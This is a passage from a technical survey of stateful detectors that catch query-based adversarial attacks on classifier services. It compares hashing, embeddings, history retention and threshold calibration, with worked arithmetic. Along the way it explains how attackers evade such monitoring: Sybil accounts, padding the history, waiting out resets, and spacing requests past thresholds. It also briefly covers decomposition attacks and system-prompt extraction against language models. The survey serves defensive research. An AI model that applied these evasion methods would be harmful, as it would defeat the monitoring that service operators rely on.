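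Step 4 sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50, so identical pictures always yield the same 50. Hash values look random, so these come from windows scattered unpredictably over the picture, and the salt prevents an attacker from computing which windows they are. If step 4 picked 50 windows at random instead, two identical CIFAR-10 pictures would share fewer than one hash on average, because each would contribute a different random sample of its roughly 3,000 windows.

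A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and Blacklight uses a window of 20 for it. The number of windows is therefore

3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053.

Suppose one value changes enough to land in a different interval. That value belongs to at most 20 windows, so at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change. Of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint, the expected number that change is

50 × 20 / 3,053 ≈ 0.33.

A new hash can also be large enough to push an old one out of the top 50, which raises the expected loss slightly, to nearly 0.6. The two fingerprints still share more than 49 of their 50 hashes on average, above the threshold of 25.

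By the same arithmetic, 76 changed values alter 1,520 hashes, about half of the total, if they lie far enough apart that no window contains two of them. A solid patch has to cover about 1,500 values to alter as many hashes, because neighbouring values share most of their windows. A large sticker on part of a picture therefore changes the fingerprint less than specks scattered all over it.

Most attacks change every value slightly, and whether two such pictures match depends on how many values cross into another interval. A change of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale is about a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. If the values are spread evenly within their intervals, about 0.5% of them cross a boundary. A window of 20 values then stays intact with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, so the pictures share well over 40 of their 50 hashes. If every value changes by 0.05, the full budget in these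 experiments, about a quarter of the values cross a boundary and only about one window in 360 stays intact, so the pictures share almost no hashes. Blacklight can therefore fail to match an original with its finished adversarial example. It catches the attack because the trial pictures in between differ from one another by much less than the budget allows.

Li and colleagues also derive a bound for the general case. If D of the N hashes differ between two pictures, and each fingerprint keeps S of them, the probability of sharing more than T is at most

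Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to the smaller of S and N − D,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance of getting more than T unchanged hashes when drawing S at random. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, the real probability stayed close to the bound and fell quickly as D increased. That is the behaviour a defender wants, provided that honest pictures differ in many more hashes than attack pictures do.

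In tests on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. Detection took 2 to 6 requests on average for most attacks, and 7 for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack took more, from 19 requests on the handwritten digits to 48 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attack's slow convergence and to its starting from a picture of the target class. The starting point cannot fully explain the difference, since HopSkipJumpAttack starts the same way. With the threshold at 25, the false alarm rate on ordinary test pictures was below 0.1%.

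On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' design needed 52 to 54 requests to detect the same five attacks. Most of that gap arises because the design waits for 50 neighbours. Blacklight needs only one match, so it also flags an honest customer who uploads the same file twice, since all 50 hashes agree.

Li and colleagues rejected the standard hashes for similarity search. They argued that locality-sensitive hashes cannot capture small differences in large files, and that locality-preserving hashes are too easy to reverse and manipulate. Blacklight's own hashes still allow a fast search because the detector can look up each of the 50 values in a table, so search time hardly depends on the size of the history.

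### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is meant to be the same, or nearly the same, for two pictures that look alike to a person. In *PIHA*, Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) proposed a stateful detector based on one. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA first applies a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, including much of the noise that an attack adds. It then converts the picture to a format that separates brightness from colour, divides it into blocks, and computes a hash from the local binary patterns in each block. The detector flags a new request if its hash differs from an earlier one in a small enough share of positions.

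A local binary pattern records which of a pixel's neighbours are at least as bright as the pixel. If a pixel has the value 100 and its eight neighbours are 90, 105, 98, 120, 101, 99, 80 and 100, the pattern is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Adding 13 to all nine values leaves the pattern unchanged because it doesn't change their order of brightness. In Blacklight, the same brightening would move about a quarter of the values into another interval and change nearly every window. PIHA should therefore recognise a uniformly brightened copy that a single Blacklight comparison would miss, unless many pixels were already close to white.

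Tolerance of this kind does not guarantee better detection. Feng and colleagues ran six unmodified attacks against both detectors and ended each run at the first collision. No attack succeeded against Blacklight, but 29% of Square attacks on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet succeeded against PIHA. The Square attack changes random squares within the picture. Its successful runs took only about three requests on average, so PIHA had very few earlier requests to compare.

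PIHA's results against NES are harder to excuse, because 14% of attacks on ImageNet and 39% on a collection of celebrity faces got past it, after an average of 9,283 and 7,894 requests respectively. In those runs, the detector compared thousands of related pictures without finding two similar enough to raise an alarm. A hash that ignores harmless changes is useful only if it also ignores the changes an attack makes, and if the threshold is loose enough to allow for any it doesn't ignore.

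Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker can manipulate perceptual hashes, changing the hash a lot while barely changing the picture. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested this with attackers who could only submit pictures and see the results, and found deployed hashes more robust than earlier papers had reported. This is encouraging for perceptual hashing, but the paper tested algorithms other than PIHA, so it doesn't settle how well PIHA would resist such attacks.

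### Similarity between texts

Attacks on text classifiers also produce long series of similar requests. In a typical attack, the attacker replaces one word after another with a synonym and checks how the classifier's verdict changes. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a detector called Stateful Query Analysis, which examines the history for suspiciously similar sequences of requests that could lead to an adversarial text. A thesis notice from the University of Guelph describes it as a standalone filter that works alongside an existing language model, so a company would not have to retrain its classifier.

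The paper reports a detection rate of over 99.9% against several attacks. How useful this is depends on the false alarm rate, which could be high because honest texts can be very repetitive. Many customers write "great product, fast delivery" in their reviews, and a company may send thousands of messages from one template.

Window fingerprints are also poorly suited to short text, even though the method was first developed for text. The sentence "The film was terrible and far too long" has eight words and therefore six three-word windows. Replacing "was" with "seemed" changes three of them. In a CIFAR-10 picture, changing one value affects at most 20 of 3,053 windows, or 0.7%. A single synonym likewise changes only a small share of the windows in the long documents that a plagiarism checker compares, but it can change a large share in the short messages that a filter checks. Li and colleagues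 left extending Blacklight to language for future work.

A learned embedding avoids this problem because it can place "terrible" close to "awful". But the more loosely it matches paraphrases, the more often it will also group honest messages that share a subject.

### When closeness is not enough

All of these methods measure how close a request is to earlier ones. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare the new request with one stored request at a time. Honest requests can be unexpectedly similar, which makes the verdicts unstable, and an attacker can adjust the step size of the search to keep the distance between requests just above the detection threshold.

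Surveillance cameras illustrate the first problem. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack requests into 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 stills from camera feeds. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on ImageNet, and most of the errors involved the stills. The paper defines this rate as the share of flagged requests that belonged to no attack, but the reported figures do not quite fit that definition. They may instead be the share of honest requests that Blacklight flagged, since the stills made up 29% of the honest requests. Tuning Blacklight to remove these errors lowered its average true positive rate from 0.97 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.54 on ImageNet.

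Lee and colleagues keep a similarity check as the first stage and add a second stage. For each group of similar requests, they track the score of the class that the classifier predicted for the first request. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next request, so the scores should depend on earlier ones. They check for this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series are correlated over time. The service can run this test even if it returns only labels to customers, because it still has the scores.

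With both stages, the average true positive rate was 1.00 on both datasets, and the false positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. The second stage delays detection because it needs at least 15 similar requests. On average, the detector took 20 requests to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

Honest video might not always pass this test. When a person walks towards a camera, the classifier's score may well rise steadily from frame to frame. The main experiment could not reveal this because it shuffled the stills, which removes any trend. In a separate experiment with successive stills, the detector flagged none of the honest sequences. This is better evidence, but it comes from only a few camera feeds.

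Park and colleagues use the angle between successive changes instead of closeness. Their detector collects the last 256 values in a histogram and gives it to a small neural network trained to recognise attacks. On classifiers not used in its training, it detected over 99% of the requests from each of six attacks. On CIFAR-10 it correctly named the SimBA attack only 5.6% of the time, but recognised it as an attack in every case. This suggests that the network learned patterns common to searches, as well as patterns specific to each method.

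The angle is unaffected by step size, which helps if an attacker spreads the requests out, but it depends on the order in which they arrive. If another customer's picture comes between two trial requests, the three-request pattern breaks, so the service must first work out which requests belong together. A window of 256 requests is also long compared with attacks that finish in a few hundred requests.

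A fast comparison can miss similar pictures that a slower one would match. Lee and colleagues treat fingerprints as approximations of an ideal measure that would be too slow to compute, such as the smallest distance between any part of one picture and any part of the other. They call a pair of pictures an (ε, δ)-adversarial example on the metric if the ideal distance is at most ε but the approximate distance is at least δ. Such a pair fools the detector much as an ordinary adversarial example fools the classifier. They found such pairs for Blacklight in its recommended configuration. In their own system, they hide extra randomness in the rounding step to make these pairs harder to find.

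| Method | Data type | Search cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Images | Grows with the history; requires full copies | Small rotations, shifts and brightness changes |
| Learned embedding (Chen and colleagues) | Images; a malware version exists | Grows with the history | Needs training for each data type; encoder must stay secret |
| Hash fingerprint (Blacklight, Li and colleagues) | Images | Nearly constant | Flags honest near-duplicates; sensitive to scattered changes |
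| Perceptual hash (PIHA, Choi and colleagues) | Images | Compares short hashes | Missed some unmodified attacks; resistance to manipulation disputed |
| Stateful Query Analysis (Maghsoudimehrabani and colleagues) | Text | Depends on how much history it examines | Honest texts can be repetitive |
| Angle between changes (Park and colleagues) | Images | Constant; uses only recent requests | Depends on the order of requests |
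| Similarity plus score trend (Lee and colleagues) | Images | Fast lookup, then a limited number of groups | Needs a longer series; honest scores may also drift |

Early tests of the detectors gave near-perfect results, but Feng and colleagues later adapted existing attacks to the detectors and raised the attacks' success rates from almost zero to almost 100%.

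## Choosing whose requests to keep, how many and for how long

A detector can match a new request only with earlier requests that it still stores and searches. Suppose an attacker sends one version of the dog photograph from one account on Monday and the next from another account on Wednesday. Even with a perfect similarity measure, the service misses the pair if it searches each account separately or deleted Monday's record on Tuesday. The designer therefore has to decide whose requests to put in the request history and when to remove them.

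### One history per account or one for everyone

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate history for each account. Feng and colleagues report that IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware classifiers in industrial networks, does the same, while Blacklight and PIHA search a single history of everybody's requests.

A per-account history works against an attacker who has only one account or finds new ones expensive. It is also short, which makes it quick to search, and one customer's uploads can't raise an alarm about another's. Its weakness is Sybil accounts, because, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* points out, the service does not know that requests from an attacker's old and new accounts come from the same person. Chen and colleagues' detector never finds enough neighbours to raise an alarm if the attacker sends only 50 requests from each account. The median HopSkipJumpAttack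 on CIFAR-10 uses 957 requests, so it would take 20 accounts. The service has no reason to ban any of them, so the attacker can use the same 20 again once the old requests have expired.

How much this matters depends on what an account costs. Chen and colleagues assume that each account has some practical cost. Feng and colleagues assume that Sybil accounts make the cost minimal, and conclude that an attacker can break the design trivially. Each assumption probably fits some services. An account costs little at a free image tool that asks only for an email address, and more at a company that signs a contract with every customer.

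Extra accounts don't help an attacker when the detector uses a global history, because it compares each request with everyone's. *MalProtect* (2023), which describes a detector for malware classifiers, gives Sybil attacks as its reason for not distinguishing between users. The attackers who still get through are those who can wait until the service deletes their earlier requests, or who can make it delete them sooner.

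With a global history, requests from different honest customers can match. Blacklight, for example, would flag the second customer to upload a popular press photograph. Someone could exploit this, for instance by uploading a company's logo every morning so that the service refuses the company's own upload later in the day.

### Paying in time or in money

A history can't grow forever, and the simplest ways to limit it are by the age or number of its requests. Chen and colleagues calculated what each limit would cost an attacker who wants to avoid every alarm while using a single account. They assume the attacker knows in advance whether the next request would raise an alarm, which a real attacker wouldn't know. They used the most effective attack they had found, in which a neural network disguises each picture before the attacker sends it. It succeeded in 76% of runs, with an average of about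 13,400 requests and 97 alarms. All the prices below are from 2019.

Suppose first that the service keeps every request for 100 hours. Whenever the next request would raise an alarm, the attacker stops and waits 100 hours for the history to empty. The whole attack then takes

97 × 100 = 9,700 hours,

or about 404 days. To see what this costs the service, Chen and colleagues took the limit on Google's image-recognition service, which was 1,800 requests per minute for each user. A customer who sent requests at that rate without a break would send

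1,800 × 60 × 100 = 10.8 million requests

in 100 hours. Each embedding has 256 numbers of 2 bytes, so the history would take up 10.8 million × 512 bytes, or about 5.5 GB. At $0.026 per gigabyte per month, that is $0.14 a month. The same customer would have paid $16,200 for the requests, at $1.50 per thousand, so storage is hardly an obstacle.

Now suppose that the service keeps the last 10,000 requests, however old they are. The attacker no longer has to wait. Before each request that would raise an alarm, they send 10,000 unrelated pictures, which push the incriminating ones out of the history. This padding brings the total to about

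97 × 10,000 = 970,000 requests,

which cost $1,455 (Chen and colleagues round this to about $1,500). Without the detector, the attack would have cost about $20.

A limit by number does little against an attacker with money, because at 1,800 requests a minute the padding takes only nine hours. Under a limit by age, a patient attacker can still succeed for the original $20 by waiting more than a year. A service could combine the limits by deleting a request only when it is more than 100 hours old and at least 10,000 newer ones have arrived. The attacker would then have to pay for the padding and also wait more than a year.

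Both figures depend heavily on the attacker having only one account. Each round of padding costs $15, so an attacker who can open a new account for less would do that instead. With 98 accounts, the attacker needs no waiting or padding. Both figures are also proportional to the number of alarms, so an attack that raised 10 alarms instead of 97 would take about 42 days or cost $150.

### Sliding windows over everyone's traffic

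If a detector keeps a fixed number of requests from all users, honest customers' requests push an attacker's earlier ones out of the history. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that keeps the latest 5,000 requests from all users. It was built to catch attempts to extract information about a classifier's training data, which, like evasion attacks, rely on long series of similar requests. On a service that receives a million requests a day, 5,000 requests cover about seven minutes.

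They also work out how thinly an attacker can spread requests over such a window. Say the service handles Q requests a day, the window holds w of them, and the attacker needs M requests within T days. Even with perfectly regular spacing, only about Q × T / M requests arrive between one attack request and the next. Some window must therefore contain at least

⌈ w / ⌈ Q × T / M ⌉ ⌉

attack requests, where the brackets mean rounding up. In their example, Q is a million, w is 5,000, and the attacker wants to send 50,000 requests in 30 days. One attack request then arrives among every 600, and some window contains at least 9 of them. To keep to one per window, so that the detector never has two to compare, the attacker needs w × M / Q = 250 days.

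The result depends on the length of the attack. The same formula gives less than five days for the 957-request HopSkipJumpAttack. To stretch that attack to a year, the service would need a window of about 381,000 requests, which is still quite manageable.

An attacker can also use the waiting time to work on other pictures. Ko and colleagues tested this by attacking 2,500 pictures in parallel, with attack requests making up half of the traffic. By the time the attacker returned to a picture, its previous version had just left the window. The detector missed 90% to 98% of the attack requests. With a window of 100,000, it missed 9% to 30%, but in most of the tests it also raised more false alarms. The attacker had spaced the requests for the smaller window. Someone who knew about the larger one could evade it in the same way, but would need about 20 times as long.

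### Clearing and resetting

Some designs delete stored requests all at once. Chen and colleagues' detector can clear an account's history after an alarm, which makes sense if the service then closes the account and the attack ends there. Li and colleagues tested it against attackers who continue from other accounts. The detector flagged less than 2% of the attack requests, in line with its limit of one alarm every 51 requests. When the service refused only the flagged requests, 78% to 100% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded.

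Blacklight keeps its history after an alarm but periodically, for example once a day, empties it and chooses a new salt. An attacker who knows this can stop at every refusal and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues ran each of their five attacks 100 times in this way against a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last column of the table converts the average number of resets into years, assuming one reset a day.

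| Attack | Resets needed | Requests sent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,092 | 1,125 | 3 years |
| Boundary Attack | 2,285 | 6,160 | 6 years |
| ECO | 5,132 | 5,133 | 14 years |
| NES, query-limited version | 11,471 | 12,695 | 31 years |
| NES, label-only version | 65,837 | 67,099 | 180 years |

Most of these attacks got little more than one request past the detector per day, so an attack takes roughly as many days as it needs requests. One that needed only 100 would take a little over three months. The reset interval matters just as much. With hourly instead of daily resets, the fastest attack would finish in six and a half weeks rather than three years. Using extra accounts or working on many pictures at once would not speed it up, although working on many pictures would produce many finished examples in the same time. The test used unmodified attacks, so an attacker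 who could disguise several requests a day would finish sooner.

*MalProtect* keeps a sliding window instead of resetting, so the history is never suddenly emptied. This is especially useful for detectors that need many neighbours. With a daily reset, an attacker facing a 50-neighbour rule could send 50 requests just before midnight and 50 just after. Changing the salt has the same effect as emptying the history, because fingerprints made with different salts can't match. To change salts regularly without this gap, a service could keep two overlapping histories and reset them twelve hours apart, but it would have to store everything twice.

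### Keeping the suspicious requests instead of the latest

Padding works because the detector discards the oldest requests, whatever they contain. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried discarding the least suspicious ones instead. They studied decomposition attacks on language models, in which a user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Their first detector read only a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 because its classifier could take in a limited amount of text. It worked well when about half of the requests were harmful, but failed once the attacker mixed in many innocent ones.

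Brown and colleagues' second detector scores every request for harmfulness and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old those requests are. A language model then reads the 30 together and decides whether the user is dangerous. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Judging the 30 requests together instead of one request at a time helped the larger of two 2024 models more. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, and from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task.

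Heavy padding still raised false alarms for every classifier tested. It can also crowd out the evidence. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, of which 4 are harmful. If one innocent request in ten scores higher than the harmful ones, about 40 innocent requests compete for the 30 places, and the harmful ones drop out. The method therefore depends on how well the scores separate harmful requests from innocent ones. It also keeps a separate history for each account, so it has the usual trouble with Sybil accounts.

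*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies a similar rule to attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. Its detector links related requests within a session into groups and keeps the 20 groups with the highest risk. It discards the others, starting with those that have gone unused the longest. The paper admits that resets may give slow attacks a limited opening, but argues that an attacker must rebuild a suspicious pattern in every cycle. That holds if an attacker needs several related requests to make progress in each cycle, but the pause-and-resume attackers against Blacklight needed only about one.

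Lee and colleagues also store groups of similar requests, and when space runs out they drop the groups that have gone longest without a new member. It makes sense to keep groups from active attacks over those from old ones, but an attacker can get a group dropped by leaving its picture alone for long enough. Flooding the service with pairs of near-identical decoys might get it dropped sooner, because each pair could start a new group.

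### Storage and search time

The table compares the space that one stored request takes up. For full pictures, it assumes one byte per colour value and no compression.

| What the service stores | Bytes per request | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet picture (224 by 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 150.5 GB |
| Full CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels) | 3,072 | 3.1 GB |
| Embedding of 256 numbers | 512 | 0.5 GB |
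| Blacklight fingerprint | 1,600 | 1.6 GB |

A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes in total. Li and colleagues print 160 bytes, but this must be a slip, because they also give a total of 2 GB for a million requests. The fingerprint is about half the size of a small picture and about 1/94 the size of a large one.

Search time limits the history more than storage does. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million stored pictures, using five threads on a six-core server. At that speed, the server could check about 62 requests a day. Checking stored embeddings one by one is tolerable for one account's 10,000 requests, but not for a large service's entire traffic, so a global history more or less requires an index.

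Blacklight used a table lookup to compare a request with 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds. The lookup time usually stays nearly constant, but if thousands of pictures share a plain black background, they may also share hashes, and the lookups then return long lists. Li and colleagues used longer windows for the handwritten digits because those images have black backgrounds.

Ko and colleagues found that Blacklight slowed down modestly over a long run. It took nearly 14 hours to process about 1.2 million requests, or roughly 2.1 million a day. A test on 10,000 small pictures, with a history less than a hundredth as long, had implied about 2.5 million a day.

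Search can also be fast with learned features. Ko and colleagues describe each picture by the internal values of a neural network and draw 2,048 random planes through the space of those values. For each plane, one bit records which side the picture falls on. Similar pictures mostly fall on the same sides, so the detector uses the bits to group pictures and makes exact comparisons only within a new picture's group. With a 5,000-request window, their system used less than 3 GB of memory and could process more than 2.2 million 32-by-32 pictures a day. For 64-by-64 pictures, it could process about 540,000 a day.

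Lee and colleagues save space with a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which values have appeared before, with a small chance of wrongly reporting a new value as seen. A filter with a 1% error rate typically needs about 10 bits per value. Their CIFAR-10 detector samples 45 windows from each picture, so a million requests would fit into about 54 MB, compared with 1.4 GB for full 32-byte hashes. Occasional errors do little harm because the detector requires more than 33 matching windows. But a standard Bloom filter can't delete single entries, so the service has to rebuild it periodically, which brings back the problem of resets.

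### What stored requests reveal

A request history is also a record of what customers sent, which may include medical scans or private documents. Storing embeddings instead of pictures keeps casual readers from seeing the pictures, but embeddings are designed to show which pictures are alike, so a thief who has both the embeddings and the encoder can encode a known photograph and find every customer who submitted something similar. Someone may also be able to reconstruct a picture from its embedding, since nothing in the training penalises the encoder for preserving recognisable details.

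Salted hashes reveal less than unsalted ones. Someone without the salt can see from matching hashes which accounts sent near-copies of the same picture, but can't tell what it showed. However, the server needs the salt for every request, so a thief who copies the history may well get the salt too. The thief could then hash any photograph they suspect a customer sent and look for a match.

With the salt, a thief can also guess small pieces of a picture. Blacklight's rounding leaves only six possible levels for each value, so a window of 20 values has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible contents, but most windows in real pictures are fairly smooth, and a thief would try those first. Each correct guess reveals about seven neighbouring pixels in coarse shades, but not their position. The 50 windows cover at most 1,000 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. For an ImageNet picture, where Blacklight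 uses windows of 50 values, they cover less than 2%. A thief can therefore easily confirm a suspected photograph, but would struggle to reconstruct a large unknown one. If the service destroys the old salt at every reset, fingerprints left in a backup become useless for either purpose.

A global history can also leak information to ordinary customers. If Blacklight refuses a picture that a customer has never sent, the customer learns that someone else has probably submitted nearly the same picture since the last reset. This could matter if the picture is someone else's confidential photograph that the customer shouldn't have. A per-account history doesn't have this problem.

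Contracts that limit retention restrict all of these designs. A promise to keep nothing after the answer clearly rules out stored pictures and, on a strict reading, embeddings and fingerprints too, because both come from the request and can confirm what it contained. A 24-hour limit would still allow Blacklight's daily reset, but it would shorten Chen and colleagues' 100-hour history, letting their patient attacker finish in 97 days instead of 404. Brown and colleagues' method fits such contracts worst, since it must keep the text of each user's most suspicious requests for a language model to read. A provider that offers no-retention accounts has good reason to check who gets one, because an attacker on such an account faces only single-request filters.

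## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

The detector needs a rule for how similar two requests must be before it raises an alarm. If the rule is too loose, it flags an honest customer's two snapshots of the same dog, and if it is too strict, it misses an attacker who spaces the trial pictures a little further apart. A company can measure false alarms on its own traffic but can rarely measure missed attacks, because it usually has no log of real attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues explain that designers usually fix a false alarm rate (the share of legitimate requests that the detector flags) and accept the resulting detection rate.

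### Reading a threshold off honest traffic

The company takes a sample of past requests that it believes to be honest and replays them through the detector in their original order, with a history as long as the one it will use in service. It records the distance from each request to the nearest stored one, sorts these distances, and sets the threshold τ so that the chosen share of them falls below it. With a million requests and a target of 0.1%, τ goes between the 1,000th and 1,001st smallest distances.

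A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If 10 of 10,000 honest requests raise an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. If none do, it could still be as high as 0.03%.

The sample may also contain an attack that nobody noticed. Suppose that 960 of the million requests came from one attacker's search. These requests probably have closer neighbours than almost all the others, so they would make up 960 of the 1,000 requests below τ, leaving only 40 honest ones. The real false alarm rate would then be about 0.004% instead of the intended 0.1%, and τ would be lower than intended, making the next attack harder to detect. The company should therefore inspect the closest matches before fixing τ. It should also recalibrate τ periodically, since one new customer with a camera feed can change the traffic overnight.

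### Why a test set gives the wrong answer

Researchers mostly calibrate thresholds on collections such as CIFAR-10, where the pictures show different things and arrive in shuffled order. Real traffic also contains files sent more than once, bursts of photographs and stills from fixed cameras. The table shows how often two detectors flagged various kinds of benign pictures. The first five rows come from Park and colleagues, and the last comes from *Query Provenance Analysis*.

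| Honest traffic | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, shuffled | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet pictures, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% |
| Infrared pictures taken from the air | 16.92% | Needs colour |
| Heads from successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% |
| Frames from 100 videos of faces | 31.68% | 23.66% |

An honest customer whose camera sends one still per second would submit 86,400 a day. At the rate in the last row, Blacklight would flag about 27,000 of them. A designer who looked only at the first row would expect no false alarms.

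Tightening the threshold removes false alarms, but the detector then misses many attacks. Lee and colleagues built 100 sequences of 50 requests for each of four kinds of traffic: attacks, randomly chosen pictures, noisy copies of a single picture, and successive camera stills. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight with its default settings flagged all 100 attacks, but also 97 of the sequences of noisy copies and all 100 sequences of stills. After tuning, it flagged no benign sequences but caught only 53 of the attacks. On ImageNet, the tuned version caught 41.

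None of these three papers measured how often customers resend a file. Blacklight flags resent files at any threshold, but exact copies are easy to exempt. The service can recognise them with an ordinary checksum and return the stored answer, so an attacker learns nothing new. This doesn't help when a phone compresses a photograph again for each upload, because the files then differ.

### What scale does to a small error rate

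A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but its consequences depend on how many honest requests there are for each attack request. Let B be the number of benign requests in a day, f the false alarm rate, and A the number of attack requests that the detector flags. The share of all flags that point to an attack is

A / (A + f × B).

**Illustration 1.** A service receives 10 million benign requests a day, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That makes 10,000 false flags. On the same day, the detector flags 960 requests from one attack, about as many as a median HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10 sends. The attack then accounts for

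960 / (960 + 10,000) ≈ 8.8%

of the flags, so more than nine in ten point to honest requests. If the service closed an account at every flag, thousands of honest customers could lose theirs in a day. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0096%, or about one in 10,400.

Grouping similar flags helps somewhat. All 960 flags concern versions of one picture, so an analyst who groups them sees one large case among thousands of small ones. But the stills from a single wall camera also form one large case, so the size of a group alone doesn't show whether it is an attack.

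The second problem of scale comes from the history. Suppose that a benign newcomer matches any given stored request with probability p, independently of the others. With n stored requests, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

**Illustration 2.** The second column of the table shows the false alarm rate when p is one in a million. The third shows how small p must be to keep the rate at 0.1%.

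| Stored requests | False alarm rate at p = 1 in a million | p needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in a billion |

A threshold that works in a test with 1,000 stored pictures can fail completely on a service that stores a million. A small test set can't reveal the problem, because it takes billions of comparisons to measure a probability of one in a billion. 10,000 pictures form only about 50 million pairs, while a million pictures form about 500 billion.

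The assumption that every newcomer has the same p is unrealistic. Most photographs match nothing, while a popular press picture or a scan of a standard form matches many stored requests. For a given average p, this unevenness lowers the overall false alarm rate, because many of the matches fall on newcomers that the detector would have flagged anyway. It also causes the same customers to be flagged repeatedly. The formula is most useful as a warning that longer histories produce more false alarms, and a replay against a full-length history gives the actual rate.

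### The formal trade-off

Hooda and colleagues study how high a detection rate is possible at a given false alarm rate. They consider a single attack step in which the history contains a natural picture x and the attacker sends x + δ. Each of the d values in δ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation β, so the trial pictures lie further apart when β is larger.

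Their simplest model rounds every value to the nearest whole number and flags a request only if all its rounded values equal those of an earlier one. Each natural picture scatters around its own whole-number point, and a false positive, with probability α, means that the picture strays into another cell. Let s be the chance that none of the d values in δ exceeds half a step:

s = (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d,

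where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable lies below z. Then

detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − s)(1 − α).

The paper prints (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d where this report has 1 − s. The printed expression is the probability that every value moves by more than half a step, but the match breaks if even one value does. The printed bound is still true but much weaker, and the line before it in the proof supports the version given here.

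For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, s is about 99.8% when β = 0.10 but only about 7% when β = 0.15. An attacker who would almost certainly be detected can therefore almost certainly escape by spreading the trials 50% farther. Widening the detector's cells could counter this, but more natural pictures would then share a cell.

The general result covers any feature extractor H that never shrinks a distance below K_L times its original size or stretches it beyond K_U times:

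K_L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U × ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The detector flags a pair if the distance between their features is at most τ, and α is now the chance that it flags two unrelated natural pictures. This is a rate per pair, like p in the second illustration. A false alarm rate per request is far higher when the history is long. The argument has three steps:

1. If the detector matches x and x + δ, then ‖δ‖ is at most τ/K_L, so the detection rate is at most the probability of that event.
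2. Any two natural pictures closer than τ/K_U produce a false positive. Let M be the mean distance between natural pictures. By Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value using only the mean, 1 − α ≤ K_U × M / τ.
3. The second step limits how large τ can be, and putting that limit into the first gives

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α) ).

A smaller α lowers the right-hand side, and so does a larger β, because ‖δ‖ is typically about β√d. But the bound becomes restrictive only when the attacker's trials lie about as far from x as natural pictures lie from each other. In the Blacklight tests on ImageNet, the pictures in each attack were far closer together than that, so the right-hand side is practically 1 and gives a designer no usable ceiling.

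It is most useful for choosing features. Pixel distance has K_U = K_L, which gives the lowest ceiling. To do better, an extractor has to shrink the small, scattered changes that attackers make while preserving the differences between unrelated photographs. A high ratio K_U/K_L allows this but doesn't guarantee it, since an extractor that shrank the wrong changes would also have a high ratio.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on a million pictures each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 pictures and extrapolated. Every gain in detection brought more false positives, and this tradeoff worsened as β grew. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once β exceeded 0.01. PIHA's distance ratios varied more widely than Blacklight's, and PIHA detected more at the same false positive rate, as the theory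 suggests. However, the researchers estimated the ratios only from pictures with small random noise, and the theorem requires a continuous feature extractor, which neither detector has.

Wider spacing also weakens the attack. In the paper's measurements, gradients estimated with a larger β raised the classifier's error less. The paper offers a theorem to this effect, but as printed it fails for very small β, so the measurements are better evidence.

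### Looking at the changes between requests

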